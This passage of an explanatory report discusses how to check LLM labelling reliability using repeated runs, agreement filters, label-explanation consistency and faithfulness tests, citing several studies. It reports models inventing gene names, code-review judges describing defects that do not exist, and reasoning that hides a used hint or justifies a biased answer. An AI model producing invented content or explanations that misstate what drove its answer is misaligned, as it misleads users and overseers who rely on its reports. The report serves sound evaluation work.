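In another task, Claude returned 20 gene names per run that were not in the table, and invented names recurred across runs. Claude also matched none of the reference genes when it only had to list those below a threshold. Such a capable model can probably read a column of numbers, so perhaps the table never reached it in a usable form. If so, Riasat's figures would be a poor measure of Claude's ability, but they would still describe a serious fault that was not apparent from ten identical outputs.

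### Disagreement as a reason for review

Repeated runs are more useful for finding doubtful items than for correcting them. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested both uses with agents built on four models. An agent is a model that can take several steps, here searching for a paragraph, reading it and deciding what to do next. Each agent answered 200 questions from HotpotQA ten times. These questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs. Mehta then used the results to simulate two policies with three runs per question. One returns the majority answer, and the other returns an answer only if all three runs agree.

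| Model | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, vote of three | Accuracy, only if all three agree | Questions answered if all must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting added 0.1 to 2.0 percentage points. Answering only when all runs agreed added 6 to 14 points for three of the models, but only about one point for Gemini. It also left 35% to 46% of the questions unanswered. Judging from the table, the majority answers to those questions would have been right 62% to 73% of the time, so this policy withholds many right answers. It suits a team with people available to handle the unanswered questions.

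The policy can't catch errors that an agent repeats. On 5.5% to 10% of the questions, depending on the model, the agent's majority answer was wrong even though it took at most two different sequences of steps in ten runs. Such cases made up 61% of Claude's errors and 25% of Llama's, so agreement is a weaker safeguard for Claude, the more accurate of the two. Some of these cases weren't real errors. For example, the scoring rejected "Pasek and Paul" because the reference answer had an ampersand.

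Much of the link between consistency and accuracy comes from question difficulty. Once Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link disappeared for Claude and was weak for GPT-5 and Llama. This matters mainly to researchers who want to know whether consistency predicts accuracy beyond what difficulty explains. A team choosing items to review wants to find the difficult ones anyway.

A model's stated confidence is worse than its consistency across runs at identifying wrong answers. Mehta had three of the models rate their own confidence from 0 to 100 and scored the ratings by AUROC, the probability that a measure ranks a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one. The ratings scored between 0.48 and 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, while consistency across five runs scored between 0.65 and 0.74.

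Bahuguna also tried to use agreement and concluded that it fails, but with a different rule. The rule ran the model eight times and returned the most frequent answer if at least six runs agreed. Otherwise it took a vote of 64 runs. This used about a third fewer runs than always using 64, and accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points. Because the rule always returned an answer, it had little chance of improving accuracy. If the answer the model gives most often is wrong, both branches will usually return it.

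In Bahuguna's data, Qwen gave the same answer in at least 75% of runs on 59 questions, and 52.5% of those answers were right, compared with 36.9% across all questions. Declining to answer the rest would have raised Qwen's accuracy by almost 16 points, although nearly half of its answers would still have been wrong. The same policy would have lowered Llama's accuracy from 31.3% to 28.6%, though only 35 questions met the threshold. Llama scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and a model that performs this poorly on a subject can be consistent for reasons unrelated to the truth.

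Whether agreement is a useful filter therefore depends on the model and the task, so a team has to check it on its own data. Reviewing only the split votes would miss errors that the model repeats in every run, so the team should also compare a random sample of the unanimous labels with an expert's. If 59 sampled labels contain no errors, the team can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the unanimous labels are wrong, by the same calculation as for identical runs.

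### Does the explanation support its own label?

Some errors are visible within a single record because the explanation supports a different label from the one given. One test is to hide the label, ask a reader to infer it from the explanation, and compare the inferred label with the original. In the severity example, runs 1 and 5 give the same sentence with different labels. A reader would infer the same label from both, so at most one of these records can pass.

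*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) defines a similar check for models that decide whether a program meets its written requirements. A second model marks the verdict and explanation as consistent, contradictory or unclear, without judging the program itself. A contradiction is a "no" with an argument that the program is correct, or a "yes" with an argument that it isn't.

A record that passes such a test is coherent but may still be wrong. Mikhailov and colleagues studied this with 2,205 pairs of chatbot responses in seven languages. For each pair, an annotator and the judge models each chose the better response or declared a tie on five criteria, such as truthfulness and naturalness, and gave reasons. People then read a sample of the judges' explanations without seeing the responses and tried to infer the verdict. When a judge disagreed with the annotator, the readers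 inferred the judge's verdict from 87% of the explanations and the annotator's from 2%. In most of the remaining cases, they couldn't tell.

An automatic version of the test, using an NLI model, recovered the judge's verdict from only 70% of the same explanations, so a team that relied on it would overcount contradictions.

In this study, a judge's verdict counted as wrong if it disagreed with one annotator's choice, which a colleague or the project lead had reviewed. On a matter of taste such as naturalness, the judge's verdict may have been reasonable. Each judge gave only one response per request, so the study examines coherence within a run, not stability across runs. Still, there is no obvious reason a coherent argument for a wrong verdict would not recur in the next run.

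Jin and Chen tested five models on a less subjective task, judging whether programs were correct. The models often rejected programs known to be correct, and their explanations described defects that did not exist. Of 4,190 such explanations, 48% claimed that the program's logic was faulty, often without an example that would make it fail. Another 14% faulted the program for breaking a requirement nobody had stated. Someone who read only these explanations would probably find many of them convincing.

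Comparing a judge's reasons with a person's gives a better indication of whether the verdict is right. In the study by Mikhailov and colleagues, explanations for wrong verdicts scored 21% to 23% on coverage of the annotator's reasoning, while explanations for right verdicts scored 36% to 39%. But this comparison also needs information from outside the runs, in this case the annotator's reasoning.

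### Reason first or label first?

A model writes a record in order, and each token depends on the text before it. An explanation can therefore influence the label only if it comes first, and even then it may not. An explanation that comes after the label is an after-the-fact justification, unless the model reasoned before it started the record.

Bahuguna's data show that such an influence can be strong. In a new set of runs, Qwen wrote out its reasoning before naming an option, and Bahuguna recorded each option's probability at the point where Qwen named one. Even in runs that disagreed with the most frequent answer, the chosen option was typically at least 700 million times as probable as the next most probable one. The preceding text had practically settled the answer. All runs on a question began with the same prompt, so the differences between their answers must have arisen in the reasoning.

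Writing the reason first doesn't necessarily make the label more accurate. Mikhailov and colleagues compared model judges' verdicts with and without a preceding explanation. The explanation raised the average macro-F1 by 1.4 points when one request covered all five criteria, but lowered it by 1.5 points when each criterion had its own request. The gain came mainly from three weak models that produced more usable outputs when an explanation was required, while six of the other nine judges got worse.

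Asking for an explanation can change the label even if the explanation comes second, because the model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything. Jin and Chen had models answer "yes" or "no" first and explain afterwards. On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, asking for an explanation raised GPT-4o's rejection rate for correct programs from 35.9% to 74.1% and lowered its acceptance rate for faulty ones from 3.7% to zero. Perhaps the request biased GPT-4o towards finding faults. But Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed on the same tasks, and Mistral Small rejected fewer correct programs when asked to explain.

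Neither study compares the two orders with everything else equal, so the case for putting the explanation first rests mainly on how models generate text. A team can compare them by swapping the two fields in its schema and scoring both versions against expert labels. Adding an explanation field could also change stability or accuracy, so measurements made without one may no longer apply.

### Did the stated reason drive the label?

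An explanation is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. Faithfulness is different from truth. "The patient needed hospital care" can be a correct statement about the incident even if the model chose "moderate" because of an alarming headline. A reader can check the statement against the report whether or not it is faithful, but only a faithful explanation helps predict how the model will treat the next report.

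Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, 2026) looked for signs that a model has chosen its answer before it writes any reasoning. They tested five small open-weight models on four kinds of two-option question, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. They recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the last token before the reasoning began, and used a linear probe, a simple statistical method, to predict the final answer from them.

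The prediction was almost perfect on questions about anachronisms and social behaviour, with an AUC (AUROC) of 0.99 or more. The AUC was 0.81 to 0.96 on sports questions and lowest on logic puzzles, at 0.69 to 0.88. Written reasoning also improved accuracy most on the logic puzzles. The models apparently worked out more of the answer in their written reasoning when they could not find it otherwise.

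A probe could predict the answer without identifying what causes it, so Cox and colleagues also shifted a model's activations while it was writing, in the direction that the probe associated with the opposite answer. For most combinations of model and task, this changed the answer much more often than equally large shifts in random directions. Sometimes the reasoning changed to fit the new answer. One model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and concluded that an implausible sentence about him was plausible. In other cases, the model stated true facts and then gave an answer that did not follow from them.

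The intervention continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have changed the answer directly rather than through an earlier decision. The written reasoning also affected answers in some conditions. When Cox and colleagues replaced it with reasoning that contained a mistake, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms. In a test with one model trained to reason at length, the probe still had some success, but shifting the activations rarely changed the answer. The results are good evidence that small models often settle on an answer early, but weaker evidence that the leading models of late 2026 do.

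Cox and colleagues summarise two 2025 studies that found unfaithful explanations in larger models by changing the question. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to test questions and found that models that used a hint admitted it in fewer than 20% of cases. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. The models had systematic biases towards "yes" or "no" and wrote justifications for the resulting answers.

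Repetition is unlikely to expose influences such as a hint in the prompt or a bias in the model, because they are present in every run. The label and its justification can be perfectly stable even when these influences affect the answer. A stable label with varying explanations is also ambiguous. The model may have chosen the label first and produced a different justification each time, or the report may contain several good reasons for the same label.

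A more informative test is to change the source document and see whether the label changes. In the severity example, a team could delete every mention of hospital care. If the model still returns "moderate" as often as before, hospital care was not necessary for the label. Another fact may have been enough without it. The team could also change a detail that should not matter, such as the patient's gender. If this changes the label and no explanation mentions gender, the explanations have left out something that influenced the result. The voter study by Qi and colleagues used this approach when it removed gender from the prompt.

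Repeated runs show how much the label varies without any edit. If "moderate" wins by four to one before the edit and by three to two afterwards, the difference could easily be chance, but a change from 19 of 20 runs to 5 of 20 would be hard to explain by chance.
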